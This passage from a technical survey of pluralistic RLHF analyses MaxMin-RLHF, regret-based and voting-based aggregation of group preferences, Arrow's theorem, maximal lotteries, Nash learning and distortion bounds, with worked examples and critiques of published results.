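Chakraborty and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem about policies trained on a pooled reward model, which they call an impossibility result. Let $F_u(\pi)$ be group $u$'s expected reward under policy $\pi$, minus the KL penalty. Let $\pi_u^*$ be the best policy for group $u$ alone, and $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ the policy trained on the pooled reward. The theorem gives a lower bound on how far the pooled policy falls short for group $u$:

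$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi_{\text{pool}}) \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,D^2\,\beta^2 L_\pi}.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share of the comparisons. A smaller share makes the bound larger.
- $\epsilon$ is how distinctive the group is. It starts from the distance between two groups' choice probabilities, which for one pair of responses is the difference between the shares who prefer the first. $\epsilon$ is the distance from $u$ to some other group $j$, minus the largest distance from $j$ to any group except $u$.
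- $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.
- $D$ is an upper limit on the size of a response's feature vector, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in these features.
- $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. It is positive only if the responses vary in every direction the features allow.
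- $L_\pi$ is $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that the policies give to any response.

The direction of the result is plausible. A pooled reward model averages people's choices, so it should fit a group badly if the group has unusual tastes and contributes few comparisons. Chakraborty and colleagues call such a group the minority, but in their proof it is the group whose preferences are furthest from the others', and that group could contain most of the people.

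The size of the bound is much less informative because $L_\pi$ is enormous for a language model. If a response has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The guaranteed shortfall is then practically zero. The published constant is unreliable because the last step of the proof should square $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ but doesn't. The proof also assumes that the pooled reward reproduces the population's average choice on every pair, which was impossible in the earlier example of the 55 people and the 45.

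The formula for the best policy in ordinary RLHF gives a simpler and exact result. For any policy $\pi$, group $u$'s shortfall is

$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u^*),$$

averaged over prompts. This is zero only when $\pi$ is the group's own best policy. If two groups have different best policies, no shared policy can bring both shortfalls to zero, however the developer trains it. MaxMin-RLHF has the same limitation, so "impossibility" describes sharing a policy rather than anything special about pooled rewards.

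MaxMin-RLHF can do worse on this measure. The table shows the shortfalls in the two-response example when $\beta$ is 0.5 and the reference policy gives both responses equally often. The figures for the pooled reward model assume that both groups contribute the same number of comparisons and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

| Training objective | $p$ | Group A's shortfall | Group B's shortfall |
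|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Max-min | 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

The largest shortfall under max-min is more than three times the largest under pooling. The max-min rule is working as intended, since it equalizes the groups' rewards at 0.75 regardless of how much each could have had. But the theorem is a poor argument for the method, because the method is designed to raise the lowest reward, not to reduce the shortfalls that the theorem measures.

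### Max-min as a weighted sum

Maximizing the minimum looks very different from maximizing a weighted sum, but with a KL penalty the two are closely related. The lowest number in a list is also the smallest weighted average of the list, because the smallest average puts all the weight on the lowest number. If $V_k(\pi)$ is group $k$'s expected reward, the max-min objective is therefore

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda}\; \Big\{\sum_k \lambda_k V_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\},$$

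where the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. The expression in braces is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. Under these conditions, Sion's minimax theorem, a result from 1958, allows the maximum and the minimum to trade places, a step that Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) use in *MPO*:

$$\min_{\lambda} \max_\pi\; \Big\{\sum_k \lambda_k V_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

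The inner problem is now ordinary RLHF with the single reward $\sum_k \lambda_k r_k$. The outer problem finds the worst weights for the policy by shifting weight toward the group with the lower expected reward, until the groups have equal expected rewards or the better-off group has no weight left.

In the example, let $\lambda$ be group A's weight. Response a then has a combined score of $3\lambda$ and b has $1-\lambda$. With $\beta=0.5$ and a uniform reference policy, the best policy gives a with probability

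$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{3\lambda-(1-\lambda)}{0.5}\right) = \sigma(8\lambda-2).$$

The groups' expected rewards are equal when $3p = 1-p$, which means $p=1/4$. Since $\sigma(-1.10)$ is about 1/4, A's weight must be about 0.11 and B's about 0.89. Equal weights would give $p=\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88.

This result weakens the case against single rewards. A developer who scored a at 0.34 and b at 0.89 could run standard RLHF and get exactly the max-min policy. But the developer can't get those scores by pooling everyone's comparisons, because the right weights depend on each group's separate rewards.

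Without the KL penalty, no weighted sum has $p=1/4$ as its only optimum. If the penalty is weak, the weights have to be very precise. With $\beta=0.1$, raising A's weight from 0.22 to 0.27 moves $p$ from about 0.23 to 0.69.

The weights also show how much the developer asks one group to give up for another. In the example, a point of reward for B counts about eight times as much as a point for A. If MaxMin-RLHF updates the policy in small steps with a fixed learning rate, roughly one update in nine will be for A. Publishing these weights would let people judge whether the priority given to B is reasonable, which is hard to do from the term "max-min" alone.

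A developer who finds a ratio of eight to one excessive can limit the weights and still give the worst-off group some extra priority. If both weights must lie between 0.25 and 0.75, the objective becomes half the average reward plus half the minimum, and the example gives $p=1/2$.

### Film reviews and simulated annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. They created artificial preference data for two groups. The majority, with 80 percent of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. A policy trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews, but they were too long for the minority. The MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

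This experiment shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when nobody would lose from satisfying it. It doesn't test how the method handles conflicting preferences, because a review can easily be both positive and short. The majority in this dataset was also nearly indifferent to length, and the minority was nearly indifferent to tone.

A larger test used the language model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. One simulated group preferred answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. Each group had 30 simulated users for training and 10 for testing. The method sorted all of them into the correct groups by the fourth round, but this was an easy case because every member of a group followed the same written instruction and the method was given the number of groups.

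They then trained a pooled reward model on data with varying ratios of the two groups. The simple-answer group was the majority. The table gives the reward model's accuracy in predicting each group's choices, followed by the trained policy's win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preference.

| Training data | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
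|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Most of the damage to the minority has occurred by the time the majority is twice its size. At that ratio, the pooled model's accuracy for the minority is below 0.5, which is worse than chance. The majority gains little as its share grows further.

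MaxMin-RLHF's win rate is 15 points higher than the 10:1 policy's for the minority and 2 points higher for the majority. Each win rate comes from only 50 test prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so the 15-point difference could be partly luck. But MaxMin-RLHF also leads for the minorities in two other pairs of groups, by 10 points where the groups disagree over short or thorough answers and by 11 points where they disagree over friendly or unfriendly ones.

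The pooled policy trained on 1:1 data is also a fairer comparison than the 10:1 policy, because MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had balanced data too. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the group rewards from 60 users split evenly between the groups. Averaged over the three pairs, moving from 10:1 to 1:1 data accounts for nearly two thirds of the minority's improvement from the 10:1 policy to MaxMin-RLHF. A developer who knows which group each user belongs to could get that part by giving each group's comparisons the same total weight, without max-min training.

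These groups also conflict less than their instructions suggest. When two groups disagree about a pair of responses, a pooled model can match only one group's preference. With 1:1 data, its accuracies for the two groups add up to 1.37, so if both groups judged the same pairs, they must have agreed on at least 37 percent of them. This helps explain how one policy could beat the original model for both groups.

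### Minorities with little data

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tests what happens when the worst-off group is also a small part of the data. A separate reward model trained on 1 percent of the comparisons has very little to learn from. Max-min training then prioritizes that group using an inaccurate model of its preferences, so the other groups may lose while the worst-off group may gain little.

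Their remedy is to fit a few shared reward components to everyone's comparisons and give each group its own weights on them, much as *LoRe* does for individual users. A small group's comparisons then only need to determine a few weights instead of a whole reward model. The policy maximizes the lowest group reward, minus a penalty for uncertainty in the estimates.

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that cared mostly about positive tone and somewhat about length. The table shows the minority's average score on this task and on grade-school math problems. In the math task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted step-by-step Socratic explanations.

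| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared | Math, MaxMin | Math, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, a max-min policy trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the math problems. Sharing components closes much of the gap to these scores when the minority is small, but separate reward models do better on the math task once the minority provides 15 percent of the data. One would expect this if the shared components help a group with little data but can't fully represent its preferences. The MaxMin scores also vary erratically, with a better result at 1 percent than at 5, so a single training run may be unreliable.

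The theory behind SharedRep-RLHF is less convincing than the experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues give an error bound for each group that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, regardless of the group's share of them. The bound can't hold without further conditions, because a group that made no comparisons would get the same guarantee even though the data didn't determine its weights.

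The MaxMin-RLHF paper also estimates how many comparisons a developer needs to identify the worst-off group. The estimate relies on the claim that the worst-off group is the one whose own best policy spreads its probability most widely over responses. But adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model can change which group is worst off without changing any group's best policy. The claim therefore needs an extra assumption about where each group's zero point lies.

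### A group with low scores everywhere

Arbitrary zero points are also a problem during training. Wang and colleagues point out that if one group's scores are lower than everyone else's for every response, the max-min policy will depend almost entirely on that group. Adding 2 to all of group A's scores had this effect in the example. With the KL penalty, all the weight then goes to B, and the max-min policy is B's own best policy, with $p=0.12$ when $\beta$ is 0.5.

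Something similar can happen even if the scores are accurate. A group may want poems in a language the model writes badly, and max-min training would keep optimizing that group's reward even though no available policy would satisfy the group.

Minimizing the largest regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, avoids both problems, because a group's regret doesn't count satisfaction that no policy could provide. Wang and colleagues arrive at the same target by a different route. They first normalize each group's reward,

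$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r_k(x,y) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r_k(x,y')/\beta)\big],$$

and then maximize the smallest expected normalized reward, minus the KL penalty. The amount they subtract is exactly what group $k$ could achieve under its own best policy. The normalized objective is therefore the group's regret with a minus sign, and raising the smallest one is the same as reducing the largest regret.

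In the example, this gives $p=0.73$, where both groups fall short by 0.51. Wang and colleagues present their method as an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, but the two can produce nearly opposite policies from the same rewards. Regret still depends on the units of the scores, and minimizing it favors a group whose ideal policy is unusually good for it, even if that group is already better off. Max-min is the better choice for someone who thinks a group's actual level of satisfaction determines its claim to improvement, and who can measure that level.

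### Avoiding repeated reinforcement learning

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group and a long run of reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, avoids the reinforcement learning by combining policies instead of rewards. It starts with one policy for each group, which the developer can train with DPO. Minimizing the largest regret reduces to maximizing a weighted sum, just as max-min does, so the best policy is the weighted product of the groups' policies described earlier, and only the weights remain to be found.

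The algorithm starts with equal weights, samples responses from the reference policy, and reduces the weight of groups whose policies already fit the mixture well. In the example, group A's policy gives response $a$ 99.8 percent of the time, and group B's gives it 12 percent of the time. Weights of 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B produce the mixture with $p=0.73$.

In exchange, the developer has to train a policy for every group and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, keep several policies in memory. Sampling from the product is also harder than it looks from the formula, because language models produce one token at a time. Multiplying the policies' probabilities for each next token and rescaling them is practical, but it doesn't give exactly the same distribution over whole responses.

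Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF on Qwen 2.5-7B, using helpfulness, harmlessness and humor as objectives in place of groups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each policy against the reference model. With $\beta=0.5$, MPO's lowest win rate on any objective was 53.1 percent, compared with 46.1 for MaxMin-RLHF and 50.0 for a simple average of the three separately trained models. With a weaker penalty, $\beta=0.1$, the figures were 46.3, 44.6 and 44.8, so each policy lost to the reference model more often than it won on at least one objective.

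In this test, humor got a weight of almost zero at $\beta=0.1$, but the policy trained for harmlessness already scored well on humor. A low weight can mean that a group or objective is doing well without help, so it isn't evidence that the developer considers it unimportant.

Xiong and Singh also reuse separately trained policies, through the series of weighted sums described earlier. Their method needs a target for the lowest reward. They prove that if the target is close to the best achievable lowest reward, the resulting policy's lowest reward will be too. With two groups, if the target is off by 0.1, the policy's lowest reward is at most 0.24 below the best achievable.

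A target that is far too high changes the rule and can leave the worst-off group worse off. In the example without a KL penalty, a target of 0.75 for both groups gives $p=1/4$. If the developer sets the target to 2 for both groups, no policy comes near it for both. The method then picks the policy whose rewards are closest to the target in straight-line distance, which gives $p=1/2$ and leaves group B with 0.5 instead of 0.75.

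Xiong and Singh tested the method on Llama 2-7B with pairs of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its lowest score was 0.034, compared with −0.135 for MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humor, MaxMin-RLHF did better, with 1.146 against 1.097. Neither method reached the targets of 0.5 and 1.5. One win and one loss don't support Xiong and Singh's description of their results as better overall. The stronger argument for their method is that the developer can change the target or the welfare function without retraining the separate policies.

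They also let each group have its own weights on the objectives, its own degree of concern for the weakest objective, and its own threshold for being satisfied. The method then looks for a policy that comes as close as possible to satisfying every group. In seven of ten tests with two such groups, it came closer than a modified version of MaxMin-RLHF. A threshold could be easier for people to discuss than a reward score, since they can judge whether sample answers are good enough. But thresholds give a demanding group more influence than an easily satisfied one, so the developer still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable.

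## Voting over rankings instead of adding scores

The welfare functions described so far depend on the size of people's reward scores, but a developer has no sure way to compare one person's scores with another's. Voting uses only the order of each person's scores. Each personalized reward model ranks a set of candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner from these rankings. Doubling one person's scores, or adding 10 to all of them, doesn't change that person's ranking, so it can't affect the result.

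A ranking also leaves out how strongly people prefer one response to another. Someone whose scores for two responses differ by 0.01 casts the same ballot as someone whose scores differ by 3.

The developer must also choose a voting rule, and common rules can produce different results. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 people.

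| People | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Plurality, which counts only first choices, picks B with nine votes. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice. It eliminates C first. Four of C's votes go to A and two to B, so A wins 12 to 11. The Borda rule picks C, which averages 54 percent of the vote across its match-ups.

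The majority votes form a cycle. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each response wins one of these votes, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A over B, and picks B.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings has all the properties one might want. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Arrow's conditions are:

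- **Unrestricted preferences:** the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- **A consistent social ranking:** the result orders every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the social ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the social order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.

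The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which the social ranking follows one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem applies to rules that pick a winner without ranking the other options.

Borda, Copeland, instant runoff, plurality and ranked pairs all violate independence. In the earlier example, 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A, and the Borda rule puts B above A. If the 45 change their ranking to B, A, C, the rule puts A above B by 0.775 to 0.725, although nobody has changed how they rank A relative to B.

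Deciding each pair by majority vote keeps independence but doesn't always produce a consistent ranking, as the circle among the 23 people shows. Such circles can't form if preferences are restricted in certain ways, such as when responses differ only in length and everyone prefers lengths closer to their own ideal. But real responses differ in too many ways for a developer to rely on this.

Adding rewards avoids Arrow's theorem by using the sizes of scores, which his framework excludes. A developer who can't compare scores between people doesn't have that option. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that combining rankings requires weakening independence to avoid giving one person or a small group control. The earlier problem with pooled reward models, where the other candidates affect which response wins, is therefore not specific to the Borda rule.

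### A jury of reward models

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, Freedman's pipeline, holds a vote before the user receives an answer. The developer first fits personalized reward models with the low-rank method, which gives each person their own weights on shared reward components. For each prompt:

1. The language model writes a varied set of candidate responses.
2. A jury, made up of some of the personalized reward models, ranks the candidates.
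3. A voting rule picks the response that the user receives.

The developer can change the jury or the voting rule without retraining the language model. When values change, the developer recruits new people and adds their reward models to the pool of jurors. However, the system has to generate many responses to deliver one, and the jury can choose only from those.

Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from three centuries. Each person weighs six moral concerns: care, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity. The 16th-century group is 75 percent traditionalists and 25 percent reformists, the 20th-century group is half traditionalists and half liberals, and the 21st-century group is 70 percent progressives and 30 percent conservatives. Each person answered 20 comparisons. The reward models fitted to these answers matched the person's true preferences on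 86 to 91 percent of pairs of new responses.

Juries of 30 members voted on three questions, each with ten candidate answers, and Freedman repeated every vote with 200 randomly drawn juries. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When juries had ten members from each century, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. The table shows these mixed juries' most frequent winners and how often they won.

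| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have equal rights? | No, God put men in charge (55%) | Same answer (67%) | Women have earned the vote through war work (66%) | Same as Borda (66%) |
| Should the husband be head of the household? | Yes, as a king governs his realm (47%) | Same answer (41%) | Yes, he earns the final word by providing (70%) | Same as Borda (80%) |
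| Should the state punish witchcraft? | Yes (63%) | Yes (88%) | Yes (93%) | Yes (81%) |

On women's rights, the voting rule determines whether the user reads a refusal or an argument for extending the vote. Plurality and instant runoff rely heavily on first choices, while Borda and Copeland favor an answer that does well against many others.

The jury's composition mattered even more. On women's rights, the 16th-, 20th- and 21st-century juries each had a different winner, whichever rule they used. Freedman acknowledges that for a fairly uniform group, its hand-chosen weights largely determine the results.

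The 20th-century jury also voted to punish witches under all four rules, which is a reason to be cautious about the simulation. A simulated juror's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the moral concerns it upholds, so an answer that appeals to authority and purity scores well with traditionalists whether or not they believe in witches. Real people's answers also depend on such beliefs.

Drawing a different jury from the same population can also change the result. On the marriage question, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41 percent of the mixed juries. Some of the changes may be trivial, because the candidates included near-duplicates, but 30 jurors still seem too few. Adding a juror only requires a new weighted sum of component scores the system has already calculated, so a developer could easily use a much larger jury.

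Freedman suggests that a diverse jury would be harder for a language model to exploit than a single reward model, because an error in one juror has little effect on the vote. But the jurors share the same reward components. If one component gives high scores to confident nonsense, every juror with a positive weight on it has the same flaw.

To follow changing values, Freedman proposes a jury of people recruited in the last $\omega$ periods and proves a bound on how far its tastes can be from the current population's. The bound is the sum of the errors in jurors' fitted weights, the sampling error from a finite jury, and $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ for out-of-date jurors, where $\delta$ is the most the population's tastes can shift in one period. A larger $\omega$ gives a larger jury but keeps older opinions. The bound applies to tastes rather than decisions, and a tiny shift in tastes can change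 the winner of a close vote.

### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose 70 people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 30 rank them B, C, A. The language model then adds C′, a reworded version of C that everyone ranks just below C. The table gives the Borda scores.

| Response | Without C′ | With C′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| C′ | – | 0.10 |

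The Borda rule switches from A to B, although 70 people still prefer A. Everyone prefers B to C, and with the copy of C added, the rule counts that preference twice. With ten versions of C, B would score 0.94. Instant runoff still picks A because 70 people rank it first, and Copeland's rule still picks A because it beats every other response by 70 to 30.

Near-duplicates are much more common among generated responses than among candidates for office. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's samples tend to cluster around a few answers, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses, as well as on what people want. A pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, so how it ranks A against B can depend on how many times the language model paraphrased C.

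Deleting exact copies doesn't remove paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight in reward-model training to responses that have many similar ones. The method represents each response as a point in space and weights it by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. If C and C′ each get half of C's original weight in the example, A leads again by 0.70 to 0.65. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-duplicate has little effect under this method if people's preferences change gradually across the space.

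The developer still has to decide which responses are similar. If two medical answers differ only by the word "not", a measure based on wording would treat them as near-duplicates, and the method would then give less weight to a difference that could be vital to a patient.

Under plurality, copies of an option split its vote. In the 55–45 example, plurality picks A, but if A's supporters divide 28 to 27 between two versions of it, B wins with 45. Instant runoff eliminates one version and passes its votes to the other, so A still wins. Freedman chose instant runoff as the main rule for this reason. Instant runoff is only guaranteed to prevent this vote splitting when every juror ranks the copies next to each other.

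Copeland's rule has no such general guarantee. In the 23-person example, adding a copy of C that everyone likes exactly as much as C breaks the three-way tie in B's favor, because B now beats two options, C and its copy.

Instant runoff can eliminate a good compromise early. Suppose 40 people rank A, B, C, another 35 rank C, B, A, and 25 rank B, A, C. B has the fewest first choices, so it is eliminated and A wins. But 60 people prefer B to A, and 65 prefer B to C. This seems a more serious fault for a general-purpose assistant, where many people would accept a sensible second choice, than for a test of who has the most committed supporters. One solution is to group near-duplicates first, then use a rule that considers the whole ranking.

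### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Whichever response a rule picks for the 23 people, a majority would prefer another one. A lottery over responses can avoid this. Let $p$ be the probabilities with which the developer serves each response. It is a *maximal lottery* if, for every other lottery $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;z\sim q}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12,$$

where $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and identical responses tie at one half. A randomly drawn person is then at least as likely to prefer the response drawn from $p$ as the one drawn from $q$. John von Neumann's theorem on two-player games guarantees that such a lottery exists.

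For the 23 people, the maximal lottery gives A with probability 3/11 (27 percent), B with probability 7/11 (64 percent) and C with probability 1/11 (9 percent). In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins here are 3 votes for B over C, 7 for C over A, and 1 for A over B.

When one response beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the 55–45 example it always gives A, while the proportional methods described earlier give B 45 percent of the time. The lottery's randomness therefore helps resolve conflicts between majorities but doesn't give minorities a share of the responses.

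Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't disturb a maximal lottery but near-copies can. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49, so the lottery always picks A. Add a reworded version of A that beats A by 51 to 49 but loses to B by 51 to 49. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, so B's probability rises from zero to one third.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to entire policies. It looks for

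$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Developers can't list every possible response, so they approach the solution by self-play, training the policy to produce responses that people prefer to those of its own earlier versions. A developer with personalized reward models can estimate these preferences by counting how many models rank one response above the other. No response needs an overall score, so the method doesn't have to force a circle of majorities into a ranking.

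In practice, developers add the usual KL penalty, so the policy still sometimes produces the response that the minority prefers. If 55 percent of people prefer A to B and the reference policy produces each half the time, the trained policy produces A 62 percent of the time with a penalty of strength $\beta=0.1$ and 99 percent of the time with $\beta=0.01$.

### How much average utility a rule can lose

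A rule that sees only which responses people prefer may pick one with low average utility. *Distortion* measures the worst case:

$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the chosen policy}}.$$

A rule with a distortion of 1 always gives people the highest possible average utility, and one with a distortion of 5 always gives them at least a fifth of that.

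As mentioned earlier, Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Each person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta[u(y)-u(z)])$, where $\eta$ measures how deterministic choices are. The researchers let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the losses don't come from a shortage of data. If each person contributes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

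$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. With more comparisons per person, the same limit applies to rules that rarely choose a response that loses to every other by majority vote. Both maximal lotteries and Nash learning achieve this limit exactly.

Pooled reward training without a KL limit does worse. For large $\eta$ its distortion is at least about $\eta$, and it is never more than $D(\eta)^2$.

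| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible distortion | Upper bound for pooled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with $\eta=10$ shows. Suppose about 5 percent of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 95 percent value that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The many mild preferences exactly balance the few strong ones, and every match-up is a 50–50 tie. Yet the first response is worth about 0.048 on average, about five times as much as each of the others, at 0.0095. A rule that receives one anonymous comparison per person can't identify the best response, so with many responses it can do little better than guess.

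The balance comes from the shape of the logistic curve. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is $\eta/4$, and it flattens as the gap between two utilities grows. Small differences therefore change people's choices more per unit of utility than large ones do. Writing $U$ for average utility, Gölz and colleagues turn this into a bound:

$$P(y\succ z)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\eta}{4}\,U(y)-\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(z).$$

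The policy from Nash learning wins at least half the time against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Substituting these two policies for $y$ and $z$ makes the left side at least zero, so the highest average utility is at most $(\eta/4)/(\sigma(\eta)-1/2) = D(\eta)$ times the Nash policy's average utility.

This argument still works when the policy must stay within some KL distance of the reference policy. Pooled reward training loses its guarantee under that limit, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$. Suppose again that $\eta=10$, and that one response, c, makes up more than 99.99 percent of the responses that people compare. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but two people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Response b wins about 2.5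 of every 10,000 comparisons with c and a wins about 2.2, so the reward model ranks b above a. If the reference policy almost never produces c and the KL limit keeps c rare, training moves the policy toward b, whose average value is 1/500 that of a.

This case requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's responses. When the two match, Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad pooled training can be, beyond the lower bound of about $\eta$. Their results are a good reason to collect comparisons from the model the developer is about to train, but they don't predict the loss in a typical system.

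The limit of $\eta/2$ also doesn't apply to every use of personalized reward models. With enough labeled comparisons from each person, a developer could estimate the size of everyone's preferences and, under the same assumptions, find the policy with the highest average utility. Turning the reward models into ballots discards the preference sizes. Suppose 51 people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, but B's average utility is about 96 times as high. Gölz and colleagues cite older work on deterministic choices, where the distortion of any voting rule grows at least with the square root of the number of responses, and Borda's is infinite.

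A developer can keep some of this information by counting each model's predicted choice probability instead of a full vote. With $\eta=10$, the 51 people would each give A only slightly more than half a vote, A's share would fall to 27 percent, and B would win. But these probabilities depend on how consistently each person chooses, so the developer must again assume that everyone is equally consistent. Full votes are safer when that assumption is doubtful, while predicted probabilities are better when the main concern is a nearly indifferent majority deciding the outcome.

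### Ranking policies by volume

The examples so far rank responses to one prompt. *Policy Aggregation* instead lets people rank entire policies for an AI system that acts in many situations. If each of 20 situations allows ten actions, there are $10^{20}$ policies that always take the same action in a given situation, far too many to list.

The solution is to measure volume instead of counting policies. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often the system takes each action in each situation, and together these lists form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Each person's expected reward changes linearly across the polytope, so a flat cut through a given policy separates the policies that person likes less from those they like more. The share of the volume on the less-liked side replaces the policy's rank for that person, and the policy's Borda score is the average of these shares across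 people.

For one prompt and three responses, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". Suppose half the population values A at 1 and C at 0, the other half has the reverse preference, and everyone values B at $m$. The share of policies worse than one with expected reward $v$ is

$$F(v)=\begin{cases}v^2/m & \text{if } v\le m,\\[2pt] 1-(1-v)^2/(1-m) & \text{if } v>m.\end{cases}$$

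| Policy | Borda score if $m=0.8$ | Borda score if $m=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always B | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A or C by coin toss | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The rule picks B when B is a good compromise and a coin toss when it isn't. This choice depends on where B falls between each person's best and worst response, which a ranking of the three responses leaves out. Multiplying the rewards for one half of the people by 100 doesn't change the choice. Ranking policies therefore keeps some information about strength of preference without requiring a common unit.

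*Policy Aggregation* adapts several other rules, including the *proportional veto core*, which lets a group with a given share of the population block the same share of policies. For example, the rule excludes a policy if 60 percent of people all prefer the same 40 percent or more of the alternatives to it, with a small margin for error. To find an acceptable policy, each of the $n$ people in turn removes the policies they like least, up to slightly less than $1/n$ of the total volume. Calculating how much to remove takes repeated volume calculations, for which fast randomized approximations exist.

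Volumetric versions of the Borda rule and of approval voting (where people support every policy in their top few percent) are harder to compute. *Policy Aggregation* proves that several of these problems are computationally hard and solves them with mixed-integer programming, which can take exponential time.

*Quantile fairness* seeks a policy that ranks high enough in everyone's ordering. It can guarantee everyone a minimum rank, because the policy at the polytope's center of mass is always better for each person than at least 37 percent of policies, however many people there are. *Policy Aggregation* finds quantile fairness especially appealing in experiments on fairness.

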